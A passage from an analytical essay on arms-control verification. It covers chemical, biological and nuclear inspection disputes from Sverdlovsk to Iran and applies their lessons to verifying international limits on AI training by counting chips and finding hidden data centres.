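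Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states tend not to use challenge inspections when a great power backs the suspected violator. The OPCW's Secretariat can't make up for this reluctance because it cannot start an investigation itself, as the OPCW (2025) reminded members in October 2025. The IAEA, by contrast, can decide on complementary access without waiting for one government to accuse another. For AI, Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that anomalies in computing data trigger inspections automatically.

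Some practical arrangements are also missing. By the end of May 2025, 51 of the OPCW's 193 members had not named an entry point for inspectors. This gap is easier to fix than the political obstacles. The threat of a challenge inspection may still deter some violations, but after nearly three decades, a government with powerful allies can reasonably expect never to face one.

### The trade-off between transparency and security

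*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) summarises the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's argument that arms control is rare because transparency conflicts with security. Each side has to see enough to judge whether the other is complying, but the same access can reveal weaknesses to exploit in a later war. An agreement is possible only if each side can safely grant enough access to reassure the other. For some weapons, no level of access meets both conditions.

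Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that this differs between technologies depending on how easily an observer can distinguish the weapon from civilian equipment and how deeply the technology is integrated into the civilian economy. Missile silos are large, fixed and have no civilian use, so satellites can count them and nobody needs to go inside. A fermenter may make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, so an inspector has to look closely, which may expose a company's commercial secrets.

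Enrichment plants fall in between. They can make reactor fuel or weapons material, so inspectors have to go inside, but most of what they see there concerns uranium. This helps explain why states accept nuclear inspectors and have never created an inspectorate for biology, although disputes over export controls and defence secrets also contributed to the failure of the BWC protocol.

The trade-off also affected the talks on banning nuclear tests. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, and Washington asked for seven. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors might have to visit the site, and Moscow worried about what else they would see there. If there were 50 ambiguous tremors a year and one was a secret test, three random inspections would have a 6 per cent chance of picking it,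 and seven would have 14 per cent. Inspectors would have done better by choosing the most suspicious tremors, but neither three nor seven inspections would have made detection close to certain.

Daley argues that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty wording, so compromising on five might not have produced a treaty. The treaty they signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not the underground tests that needed inspectors.

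Daley, a professor at Western University in Canada, applies this history to an imagined agreement between the United States and China. Each country would declare training runs above a set size in advance and let the other monitor them. A monitor might want to know how many chips a data centre has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are computing. Those facts would also show how quickly the country could mobilise its computing power, which sites do national-security work and how a leading company trains its models.

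He proposes requiring "filterability", which means that it should be technically possible to separate the answer about compliance from the surrounding secrets, and that the inspected side should be able to check what the monitor collected, kept and passed on. The Chemical Weapons Convention only partly meets this requirement. It tells inspectors not to keep irrelevant material, but the host largely has to trust them to obey. The OPCW's software did filter the data, but this left results that the organisation's own chemists couldn't fully interpret.

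Daley doubts that filtering will work against a state, and calls it "conjecture" for now. Researchers have measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but a government could combine the permitted answers with satellite images, electricity use, job advertisements and scientific papers. It could also store the answers and analyse them later with better AI. Better monitoring can therefore make an agreement harder to reach. An inspected country that fears what the other side might infer gives less data. That leaves more doubt about compliance, which opponents at home use to demand more intrusive checks, and those demands revive the fear of spying.

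This argument is persuasive about the danger, but Daley has not measured how strong the effect would be. The argument also depends on what each side wants. If both mainly want warning of the other's progress, they may tolerate some leakage. A country that expects a small lead to bring lasting dominance has little reason to admit monitors. Daley wants governments to test what each method detects and leaks before they settle their negotiating positions, but he expects this only to slow the cycle.

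### Iran since June 2025

On 12 June 2025 Iran declared a new uranium enrichment plant at Isfahan. IAEA inspectors planned to visit the next day, but Israel attacked Iran before they could. As of November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026).

The United States joined the 12-day war and bombed nuclear plants at Natanz, Isfahan and Fordow. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors by the end of June for their safety, and Iran suspended cooperation. In September the IAEA and Iran signed an agreement in Cairo on resuming inspections. *UN nuclear chief says inspectors working in Iran* (Massoud, 2025) reports that by late October inspectors were working at some sites but had no access to the three bombed ones. A second war began on 28 February 2026 and brought more strikes on nuclear sites. Inspectors visited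 the Bushehr power plant in September 2026 but could not enter any other facility, according to *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (Hürriyet Daily News).

The greatest concern is Iran's stock of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent. The IAEA estimated it at 440.9 kilograms on 13 June 2025. At 60 per cent, that contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten of the agency's "significant quantities". The IAEA normally aims to check material like this every month. According to Asharq Al-Awsat, the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, said on 18 November 2026 that it had been unable to keep track of Iran's enriched uranium for about 18 months.

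The agency therefore has an opening stock for its material balance but no closing stock. Even if inspections fully resumed, some material might remain unaccounted for. If inspectors found 400 kilograms, the missing 41 would contain almost exactly one significant quantity, and it might be under rubble or in a hidden plant. Other evidence provides only some of the missing information. Grossi said in October that there was no sign of Iran trying to repair or rebuild its damaged plants, but satellite photographs of undisturbed sites don't show where the canisters are.

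In its report of 13 November, the IAEA said it could not conclude that Iran had diverted no declared material. The wording closely follows a clause in the model safeguards agreement that lets the IAEA's board report a state to the Security Council without first proving diversion. The board had already reported Iran to the Council in September, despite opposition from Russia, China and Niger. Russia and China are likely to veto any new sanctions, according to Indian Defense News' *UN Nuclear Watchdog Chief Presses Iran For Immediate Access To Nuclear Sites* (2026).

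A government hiding uranium would keep inspectors out, but one that feared another air raid might too, so the closure is weaker evidence of diversion than it would be in peacetime. Iran has accused the IAEA of helping Israel and the United States to attack it, which Grossi "vigorously" rejects. Whether or not the accusation is true, inspectors can't verify the stock without learning where it is, and an attacker would want the same information. Filtering what inspectors learn can't solve this problem, because they need to know the location itself.

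Grossi has proposed gradual technical steps towards normal inspections. On 15 November Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said inspectors would not enter the damaged sites until the war had ended permanently and Iran's conditions had been met.

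## How accusations and denials have been settled

Since 1979, inspections have settled some disputes in which one government accused another of secret weapons work and the other denied it, but so have defectors and a confession. A dispute is settled when the evidence is good enough that governments with no stake in it stop arguing about the answer, even if the losing side never concedes. Many people claim that only an inspection can do this. That is now true of the question of what happened to Iran's uranium, but it has not been true of every dispute.

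### The tunnels at Kumchang-ni

In August 1998 the New York Times reported that American intelligence agencies had found a huge underground site in North Korea and suspected it was for nuclear weapons work. A reactor or reprocessing plant there would have broken a 1994 agreement that froze the country's plutonium production. FAS's *Kumchangni* places the site about 50 miles north-west of Yongbyon and cites South Korean reports of high-voltage wire, a large guard force and 400,000 cubic metres of excavation, enough for a 200-megawatt reactor. In October an opposition lawmaker in Seoul predicted that this site and another nearby would soon produce enough plutonium for eight to ten weapons a year.

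North Korea said it stored food at Geumchang-ri and demanded $300 million to let Americans inspect the site, according to NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility*. It later dropped the cash demand and received 600,000 tons of food after the visit. Washington insisted that its food aid was purely humanitarian. The Arms Control Association reports that Washington offered a pilot potato-growing project in return for access.

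Fourteen Americans arrived on 18 May 1999 and spent three days at the site. They chose their own route and pace and could measure and film every underground area of the main complex. The official report, reprinted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999), describes tunnels that were almost all bare rock, with no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment. On 25 June the State Department concluded that the site held no reactor or reprocessing plant, finished or unfinished. The tunnels were the wrong size and shape for a plutonium reactor and poorly suited to reprocessing.

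North Korea had had nine months to remove anything incriminating, but it could not easily have changed the dimensions of a tunnel. The Americans also did not need to believe its explanation. U.S. State Department spokesman James Rubin told reporters that his government cared about the facts on the ground, not about what North Korea said the tunnels were for. The visit disproved the accusation but did not confirm the story about food, and the public record still does not explain why North Korea dug the tunnels.

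A second American team found the site unchanged a year later, according to the *State Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility* (2000). Critics objected that North Korea could still convert the site, and the 1999 report had said this was possible with substantial modifications. The finding also covered only one site, and in 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists a uranium enrichment plant it had secretly built at Yongbyon.

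### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg). After reports reached the Western press in early 1980, American officials argued that the victims had inhaled spores from a military laboratory in the city. Soviet officials said they had eaten contaminated meat.

The Soviet account had some plausibility because anthrax had long been present in the region's livestock. In 1988, two Soviet physicians came to the United States and presented details of 96 cases, 79 of which they blamed on eating infected meat. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and three future colleagues attended the meetings and found the account plausible but wanted more evidence. Meselson had been asking for years to visit Sverdlovsk, but he got permission only after the Soviet Union collapsed. His team worked there in June 1992 and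 August 1993.

By then the KGB had confiscated the hospital records. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) describes how the team reconstructed the outbreak from other sources. The team had a list of 68 dead that the Russian government used to compensate families, and checked the names against gravestones. Russian pathologists had kept notes on 42 autopsies. Relatives and friends of 43 people on the list told the interviewers where the victims had lived and worked.

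The team then mapped where 66 patients had probably been during the daytime in the first week of April. Sixty of these locations were in a narrow strip about 4 kilometres long, running from the military laboratory, Compound 19, to the southern edge of the city. Sheep and cattle had died of anthrax in six villages further along the same line, the most distant 50 kilometres away.

Five victims who lived and worked outside the strip helped to date the release. They had attended classes for army reservists at a base beside Compound 19, and the classes began on Monday 2 April. Airport weather records showed that the wind blew along the strip for most of that day, but in fewer than 2 per cent of readings during the rest of April. The first people and animals fell ill two or three days after 2 April.

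For infected meat to be the cause, it would have to have been sold, by coincidence, along the path of one day's wind. Critics objected that a leak should have made far more people ill close to the laboratory. In the team's model, the dose at the centre of the cloud fell by a factor of 40 between 300 metres and 3 kilometres, but the total dose across its width fell only by a factor of four, because the spores spread sideways as they drifted.

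The American accusation was right about the source but probably greatly overstated the amount. Meselson and colleagues estimated that between a few milligrams and almost a gram of spores had escaped. The US Defense Intelligence Agency had estimated 10 kilograms in 1986, according to Smithson's *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*.

The visitors had access to the city but not to the laboratory, and they interviewed nobody inside Compound 19. They could show where the spores came from but not what the staff had been doing with them. Officials there said they had been working on a vaccine, which the BWC allows. President Boris Yeltsin had already said in May 1992 that the KGB admitted military work had caused the outbreak, but the head of a committee he had set up soon cast doubt on that. With the map, outsiders could identify the source without deciding which Russian official to believe.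 The map came 15 years after the outbreak, and most of the delay was spent waiting for permission.

### The Soviet biological programme

Evidence about what Soviet biological laboratories were for came mainly from people who had worked in the weapons programme. Throughout the 1980s, American analysts suspected from satellite photographs, scientific papers and some informants that the Soviet Union had a large biological weapons programme. The CIA's arms control chief later said that these estimates "never had a whole lot of credibility". In October 1989, Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Leningrad research institute in the programme, defected to Britain. Smithson estimates that the programme had 40 to 50 sites and about 65,000 staff, many of whom worked for Biopreparat, which passed for a civilian organisation.

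Moscow denied the charge but, under pressure, invited American and British experts to inspect. In January 1991 they visited four institutes that Pasechnik knew well. *The Trilateral Agreement* (Kelly, 2002) is a first-hand account by David Kelly, a British microbiologist who took part in all the visits. At Obolensk the hosts closed the plague laboratories, citing quarantine. At Koltsovo technicians admitted to research on smallpox, but senior officials contradicted them. In Leningrad the staff said a sealed milling machine was for grinding salt. According to Smithson, the Soviet leadership had agreed to show only sites it had cleaned up beforehand, and Mikhail Gorbachev had ordered weapons work to resume after the visitors left.

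In January 1992, a little over two years after Pasechnik's defection, Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet Union had violated the treaty. Later that year Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, reached the United States and confirmed that the hosts had deceived the visitors. Kelly thought the visits had confirmed Pasechnik's account and encouraged Yeltsin's admission, but without Pasechnik the teams would hardly have known where to go or what to disbelieve.

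After Russia admitted to past work, the question was whether that work had stopped. In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States signed the Trilateral Agreement. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that the agreement opened Russia's non-military biological sites to visits at any time but left visits to military sites to a working group. Visitors to four non-military sites in October 1993 and January 1994 found chambers for testing airborne germs, production halls in hardened buildings, and space for weapons-filling lines.

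The inspectors never reached the military laboratories. Russia defined each site by its legal owner, so a team at the Berdsk chemical plant could inspect a suspicious neighbouring facility that shared its grounds only by giving up a visit elsewhere. Draft rules limited visits to two days. A British minister told the UK Parliament in 1999 that the working group had met only twice, both times in 1994. In April 1996 the Russian foreign minister wrote to his American counterpart, who did not reply, and the process ended. Kelly blamed Russia for refusing to account for its programme, but he also thought that all three governments had lost the will to continue. In 2025 the US State Department was still accusing Russia of modernising its old biological weapons sites.

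Moscow had demanded visits in return, which gave truthful governments a chance to prove their denials, with mixed results. In December 1991 a Soviet team toured four American sites and saw derelict bunkers and filling lines from a programme that President Nixon had ended in 1969. The team reported that the United States had mothballed its weapons capability. Alibek was on the team. When he got home, military leaders showed little interest in evidence that the American programme had ended and asked him to help make the case for keeping the Soviet one.

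A visit to Evans Medical in Liverpool in March 1994 went better. Russia suspected the company of making anthrax, but it had packaged a vaccine that another agency produced. The company let the visitors in, and Kelly, an official of the accused government, judged that the company had shown it did no prohibited work. The American drug company Pfizer was so worried about its trade secrets that Vice-President Al Gore had to persuade it to admit the Russians. Kelly lists the industry's anger as one reason the United States rejected the BWC protocol in 2001.

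### Iraq in 2002 and 2003

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged with "high confidence" that Iraq had an active biological weapons programme, larger and more advanced than before the 1991 war. They believed some production had moved onto lorries and a train. Iraq denied having any banned weapons, as it had for four years before its admissions of 1995. This time the denial was largely true.

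Inspectors returned to Iraq on 27 November 2002 after almost four years away. Hans Blix, the former head of the IAEA, led the new UN commission, UNMOVIC. In less than four months its staff carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites. They found missiles that flew further than the UN allowed, and some empty chemical warheads, but no active programme. On 7 March 2003 Blix told the Security Council that the remaining work would take months. The inspectors left on 18 March, and the invasion began two days later.

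The charge about mobile laboratories rested on a single Iraqi defector, codenamed Curveball. The US Secretary of State, Colin Powell, presented it to the Security Council on 5 February 2003. The Los Angeles Times reported in 2005 that, three days after Powell's presentation, inspectors searched the place where Curveball said the lorries were based and found a wall where he had described lorries driving through. After the war, the American-led Iraq Survey Group concluded that Iraq had no active biological programme and found no credible evidence of mobile laboratories. Defectors had exposed the Soviet programme, and Pasechnik's claims had held up after visits to the places he described, but Curveball's account contributed to a false accusation against Iraq.

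Some American officials had dismissed inspections in advance, and the Arms Control Association observed that officials seemed conflicted about their value. In August 2002 Vice-President Dick Cheney said the inspectors' return would give "no assurance whatsoever" that Iraq was complying. Sceptics could point to the UN inspectors' mistake about Iraq's chemical weapons in 1995. A government that was 95 per cent sure of Iraq's guilt, and thought inspectors would catch four violators in five, should still have been about 80 per cent sure after the inspectors found nothing.

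But Western intelligence was no more reliable. Before the 1991 war, it failed to identify Al Hakam, Iraq's main biological weapons factory. Coalition bombing left Al Hakam intact but destroyed a baby-milk factory that had nothing to do with the programme. In 2003 the inspectors tested specific claims and found them false, which was a reason to trust the remaining claims less. Most governments outside the coalition wanted to give Blix his extra months.

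### Laboratories in Ukraine

In March 2022, soon after invading Ukraine, Russia accused the United States of running a military biological programme in Ukrainian laboratories. The United States and Ukraine denied it. The Pentagon said it had supported 46 laboratories, clinics and diagnostic sites over two decades to improve safety and track disease. The documents Russia published show American funding, which nobody disputes. The UN's disarmament chief said her office knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine and had neither the mandate nor the capacity to investigate.

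Russia tried both of the BWC's procedures. Members held a consultative meeting in Geneva in September 2022, heard both sides and agreed on no conclusion. The only earlier consultative meeting, which followed Cuba's 1997 accusation that the United States had spread an insect that ravaged Cuba's potato crop, also ended without a verdict. According to Filippa Lentzos's UNIDIR paper, both governments were nevertheless satisfied with how the members handled the matter.

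Russia then became the first BWC member to lodge a formal complaint with the Security Council. It proposed a commission made up of the Council's 15 members, which would have put both accuser and accused on the panel. On 2 November only Russia and China voted for it. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. Britain's original draft of the BWC would have had the UN Secretary-General investigate complaints that a country had used biological weapons. Lentzos writes that the superpowers assigned complaints to the Security Council instead, where each permanent member can veto an inquiry into itself or its allies.

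No international inspectors have tested the charge since. An inspection would help Ukraine only if Russia, or at least undecided governments, accepted the findings. In November 2018 Georgia let 22 experts from 17 countries into a laboratory in Tbilisi that Russia had accused of similar work. The experts reported nothing suspicious, but Russia kept making the accusation.

### Secret nuclear tests

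Earthquake sensors can detect a banned nuclear test from outside the violator's territory. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs a worldwide network that detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests. The network can identify explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3 per cent of the Hiroshima bomb, according to the CTBTO (2026).

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, an American under-secretary of state, accused China of carrying out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and preparing others with yields in the hundreds of tons. He said China had used decoupling, setting off the device in a large underground cavity so that less of the shock reaches the surrounding rock. China's foreign ministry called the claims "outright lies", according to NPR's *The U.S. claims China is conducting secret nuclear tests* (2026). It also called them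 a pretext for new American tests, which President Trump had announced the previous October.

The CTBTO first said it had seen nothing consistent with a nuclear test that day. After another American official gave a time of 9:18 GMT and a magnitude of 2.75, the CTBTO reported two very small events 12 seconds apart, too weak for it to determine the cause. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Norwegian seismology foundation NORSAR found a signal from the same region with some features of an explosion. An earthquake can also appear to have those features, especially when only one good station records it, and NORSAR said it could neither confirm nor refute the charge.

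A decoupled test could well look like this. Liang cites a 2012 study by the US National Academies, which estimated that decoupling in hard rock, such as the granite at China's test site, reduces the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40. A 300-ton test would then look like one of 8 to 15 tons. A small natural tremor could look the same. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, lists three possibilities: a test below the network's detection threshold, a test that its analysts missed, and no test at all. Other governments have not confirmed the American claim, according to *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*, a briefing from the Polish research institute PISM.

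The test-ban treaty provides for on-site inspections, but only once it enters into force. That requires nine more ratifications, including those of China, Russia and the United States. By not ratifying, the accuser is helping to block an inspection that might confirm its accusation. Inspectors who went now would probably have to drill for debris, because the radioactive gases that leak from a fresh test have decayed since 2020.

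The American charge against Russia is even harder to check. *US accuses China of secret nuclear test* (Hansler and Atwood, 2026) reports that DiNanno repeated an earlier finding that Russia had conducted "supercritical" tests, in which a nuclear chain reaction sustains itself. Such a test can release too little energy for distant sensors to detect. The two sides may also disagree about whether the treaty bans such tests. The arms control expert Jeffrey Lewis told NPR that the treaty does not define an explosion and that Russia and China may think it permits very small chain reactions. Liang says the negotiators all understood it to ban any self-sustaining reaction. An inspection could establish what Russia did but could not settle that disagreement.

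Sensor data can clear a government when the alleged violation would have been too big to miss. After two tremors in northern Iran in late 2024, people on social media claimed that Iran had tested a bomb. The CTBTO's head, Robert Floyd, cited his network's data in rejecting the claim, according to the Kurdish broadcaster Rudaw. The suspected Chinese tests would be too small for such data to rule out at present.

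The United States is trying to improve its sensors. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes an experiment with ordinary explosives meant to make muffled tests easier to recognise. The United States is also seeking site access. *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reports that the two countries were discussing visits to each other's nuclear sites in October.

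### The chips behind Chinese AI models

A similar dispute has arisen over AI. American rules bar the sale of the most advanced AI chips to China, and American officials have accused Chinese developers of training models on them anyway. Most of the accusations concern DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou. It reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips in about two months. The H800 is a weakened version of the H100 that Nvidia designed for China, and sales there were legal until October 2023.

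In June 2025 a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had large numbers of H100s and had tried to evade US export controls through shell companies in South-East Asia. Nvidia replied that, according to its own review, DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. In February 2026 a senior official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwell chips, a newer generation that was also banned, probably at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. The official would not say how the government knew. DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters, and the Chinese embassy objected in general terms to Washington's use of export controls.

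DeepSeek's figures pass a rough check, since 2,048 H800s could plausibly have trained V3 in that time. But the company said its total left out earlier research and trial runs, so the figures don't show which other chips it owned. In September 2025 it disclosed that it had used some A100s, an older chip also now banned from sale to China, for preparatory work on a smaller model. Its parent company had bought A100s before the ban, so this is not evidence of smuggling. Nvidia's support is some evidence for DeepSeek's account because Nvidia keeps sales records, but Nvidia also wants to keep selling to China and cannot track what smugglers do with a chip after a lawful sale.

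American prosecutors have proved part of the general smuggling charge without going to China. In 2025 a Texas company and its owner pleaded guilty in a case about smuggling H100s and newer H200s to China and elsewhere. The case shows that smugglers were trading in the chips, but not that DeepSeek trained on them. American officials can check how Chinese buyers use exported goods only with Beijing's consent, and nobody independent has inspected DeepSeek's data centres, so the company has no good way to prove its account even if it is true.

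### How much of the claim survives

| Accusation | Denial | Access | Result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumchang-ni, 1998 | Food store | The whole site | No nuclear plant | 10 months |
| Sverdlovsk leak, 1980 | Infected meat | The city, not the laboratory | Leak proved | 14 years |
| Soviet germ weapons | No such programme | Chosen non-military sites | Past work admitted, present work in dispute | 2 years from first defection to admission |
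| Iraq, 2002 | No banned weapons | Wide, for under 4 months | War, then no active programme found | 2 years |
| Ukraine, 2022 | Public health work | None | None | Open after 4 years |
| Chinese nuclear test, 2026 | No test | None | None | Open after 10 months |
| DeepSeek's chips, 2025 | H800s, bought lawfully | None | None | Open after nearly 2 years |

Violations can be proved without inspection. Testimony from two defectors and an admission by President Yeltsin established that the Soviet Union had made biological weapons, and seismometers detected North Korea's nuclear tests from thousands of kilometres away. One good witness or one clear signal can be enough, though the case of Curveball, an Iraqi defector who made false claims about mobile biological weapons laboratories, shows why a witness's claims should be checked.

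A truthful denial is much harder to support from outside, because people who saw nothing wrong may not have known about the violation. Most scientists in the Soviet programme did not know everything that went on in their own institutes, so many could have honestly sworn that the work was peaceful. Unless the alleged violation is too large for sensors to miss, the accused has to let outsiders inspect, and they need access to everything the accusation covers. A three-day inspection was enough to show that one set of tunnels held no reactor, but visits to four civilian institutes could not show that Russia had given up biological weapons.

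Even then, the accuser has to accept the answer. The United States accepted it at Kumchang-ni, after agreeing beforehand what its team would measure and finding that the tunnels were the wrong shape for a reactor. Before the inspectors returned to Iraq, Cheney said that their work would reassure nobody. An accused government has much less reason to open its laboratories if the accuser cannot say what finding would make it drop the charge.

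## Finding and counting AI chips

Nobody outside China can settle the argument over DeepSeek's chips, partly because no international record shows where AI chips go after their first sale. A limit on AI training would raise the same question about every country that accepted it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the RAND think tank, break the checker's task into four claims to verify:

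1. Developers did the work they declared, in the way they described.
2. That work has the properties the rules demand, such as a training run below a size limit.
3. Known data centres did no other large-scale work.
4. Nobody has a large hidden stock of chips, whether in one place or scattered.

If all four claims are true, all large-scale AI work complies. But a violator needs to defeat only one check, so the regime is about as reliable as its weakest part. It makes sense to start with hidden chips, because inspectors can't check what a chip is computing until they know it exists. Baker and colleagues prefer counting chips to tracking electricity, which has too many other uses, or algorithms, which take up almost no space.

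### How many chips it takes to break a limit

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, believes that superintelligence built with present methods would most likely kill everyone. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), its researchers propose a treaty to prevent that, with a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and developers would need approval and monitoring for any run above 10²². This limit on new runs is strict, since training DeepSeek's V3 model took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

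Owners would have to declare any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s and keep it in a monitored building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few hobbyists. The drafters also chose 16 because so few chips need a long time to break the ban. An H100 can perform almost 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 8-bit numbers, twice its speed on the more precise 16-bit numbers. At half that peak, 16 of them perform about 1.58 × 10¹⁶ a second:

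*10²² ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 630,000 seconds, or about 7.3 days*

*10²⁴ ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 63 million seconds, or about 2 years*

Someone with 16 undeclared chips could therefore pass the monitoring threshold in about a week but would need two years to reach the banned level. Someone modifying an existing model would reach a limit sooner, because the draft restricts further training of models made before the agreement to 10²³ FLOP, which the same 16 chips would reach in about 73 days.

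A hidden cluster of 100 H100 chips would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in less than four months, so for this treaty a cluster of that size is roughly comparable to the 8 kilograms of plutonium that nuclear inspectors worry about.

Other proposals have much higher limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of them, including two that would ban training only above 10²⁷ FLOP. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s would need more than three years for a run of that size, so inspectors could safely ignore much larger clusters than under a lower limit. But developers could lawfully build much more powerful models.

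A high limit would become harder to enforce over time. Scher and colleagues cite a historical estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a limit meant to hold ability steady would have to fall a hundredfold in a little over four years, and inspectors would have to find smaller and smaller clusters. The draft therefore also restricts some AI research.

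### From the factory to the buyer

Very few companies can make AI chips, whereas a technician can regrow anthrax from a trace. Nvidia designs most AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and it prints their finest circuits with machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. Three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need.

Under Article VI of the draft, inspectors would record chips during manufacture and track them through testing and packaging to installation in a declared data centre. A factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to work with today's industry, because a secret factory could not yet produce leading chips and governments could halt production at known factories if tracking failed. Inspectors would also need access to the supply chain that China is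 building for itself. Taiwan's disputed status complicates any treaty, but Taiwan already admits IAEA inspectors under an arrangement with the United States, and the drafters suggest copying that arrangement.

Factory monitoring does nothing about the chips that companies have already sold. For those, inspectors need something like the nuclear material balance:

*unaccounted chips = chips made − chips destroyed − chips declared*

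Koopmanschap and Barten start from an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group, that there are 20.2 million AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them, and attributed another 1.1 million to China as a whole and 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the remainder too, leaving perhaps a million chips unaccounted for, which they take as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. That bound is very loose, because someone with 100 chips could break the draft's ban within four months. To rule out a hidden cluster of that size, investigators would have to account for all but about one in 200,000 of the world's AI chips.

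Smuggling probably explains part of the gap. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China by 2025.

To find undeclared chips, a government could demand sales records from chip companies such as Nvidia and Huawei and from server makers such as Dell, then compare each customer's purchases with its declaration. Foreign inspectors might see only a sample of the records. The drafters argue that even a classified programme probably bought its chips through a traceable seller at some point. Like the Danish tax agency's checks, this comparison works only if the chips' owner does not control the seller's records.

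Owners could also hide chips by reporting them as scrap, much as Iraq overstated how many missiles it had destroyed. Under the draft, a broken chip counts as a working one until inspectors certify its destruction.

### Checking serial numbers

Members would have 120 days to hand over a register of their covered clusters, giving the location, type and quantity of the chips and their serial numbers where available. They would update it at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Inspectors could compare the register with the chips in the racks. MIRI's *Summary* of an earlier paper on verification notes that governments could begin such inspections almost immediately, with current technology.

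Inspectors would not have to read every serial number. Suppose a data centre lists 10,000 chips and its owner has moved 100 of them elsewhere. The sampling formula from nuclear inspection gives the number of random checks needed for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one gap:

*10,000 × (1 − 0.05^(1/100)) ≈ 295*

Inspectors would need about 2,950 checks if the 100 chips came from a site with 100,000, and about 600,000 if they could have come from anywhere in the world's 20.2 million. About 6,000 checks would probably reveal a theft of 10,000 chips from the world total. Random sampling therefore takes far fewer checks to catch a government that diverts chips on a large scale than one that takes only as many as it needs.

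The calculation also assumes that inspectors can tell when a chip is missing, but an owner could fill the slot with a broken chip and copy the missing chip's serial number onto it. Baker and colleagues suggest using identifiers that are hard to fake and video cameras to watch the chips between visits. They also suggest checking the location and owner of randomly chosen chips, from manufacture to destruction.

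Servers might eventually verify where chips are by timing their replies. If a chip replies to a server's signal within two thousandths of a second, it must be within 300 kilometres of the server, because the signal cannot travel faster than light. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away but can't speed it up. However, MIRI warns that a well-funded attacker could extract the secret key that identifies a chip and use it to reply from another machine.

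### Hidden data centres

None of these checks would find a chip that was never registered. Governments can start searching for unregistered chips by looking for the data centres that might house them. The most visible sign of a large data centre is its cooling equipment, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, which describes how analysts combine satellite images with building permits and hardware specifications. By August 2026, Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* covered 75 sites in North America, Europe and Asia.

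That catalogue shows how much outsiders can learn about companies that are mostly not hiding, but it is incomplete. Epoch says in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that many sites below 100 megawatts could together hold a significant amount of computing power. A hundred megawatts is enough for roughly 100,000 H100s.

Koopmanschap and Barten find that smaller sites are harder to recognise from above. Ten thousand H100s draw about 10 megawatts and usually need cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. This equipment would look unusual on a building of about 2,000 square metres, which is large enough to hold the chips, because only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. A site with 1,000 chips can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container,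 with cooling units of a kind found on 43 per cent of American commercial buildings.

The table lists these judgements alongside the time each cluster would need to break the draft's ban. The last two columns are the authors' estimates, assuming nobody is trying to hide the site.

| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Scher and colleagues | Koopmanschap and Barten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Easy to find | Detectable |
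| 10,000 | 28 hours | Probably fairly easy | Mostly detectable |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear | Much harder |
| 100 | 4 months | Quite difficult below this size | No distinctive exterior |
| 16 | 2 years | Challenging | Not estimated |

The evidence for the 10,000-chip threshold is thin. Koopmanschap and Barten based it mainly on one test of a program that searches satellite images for data centres. The program identified every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

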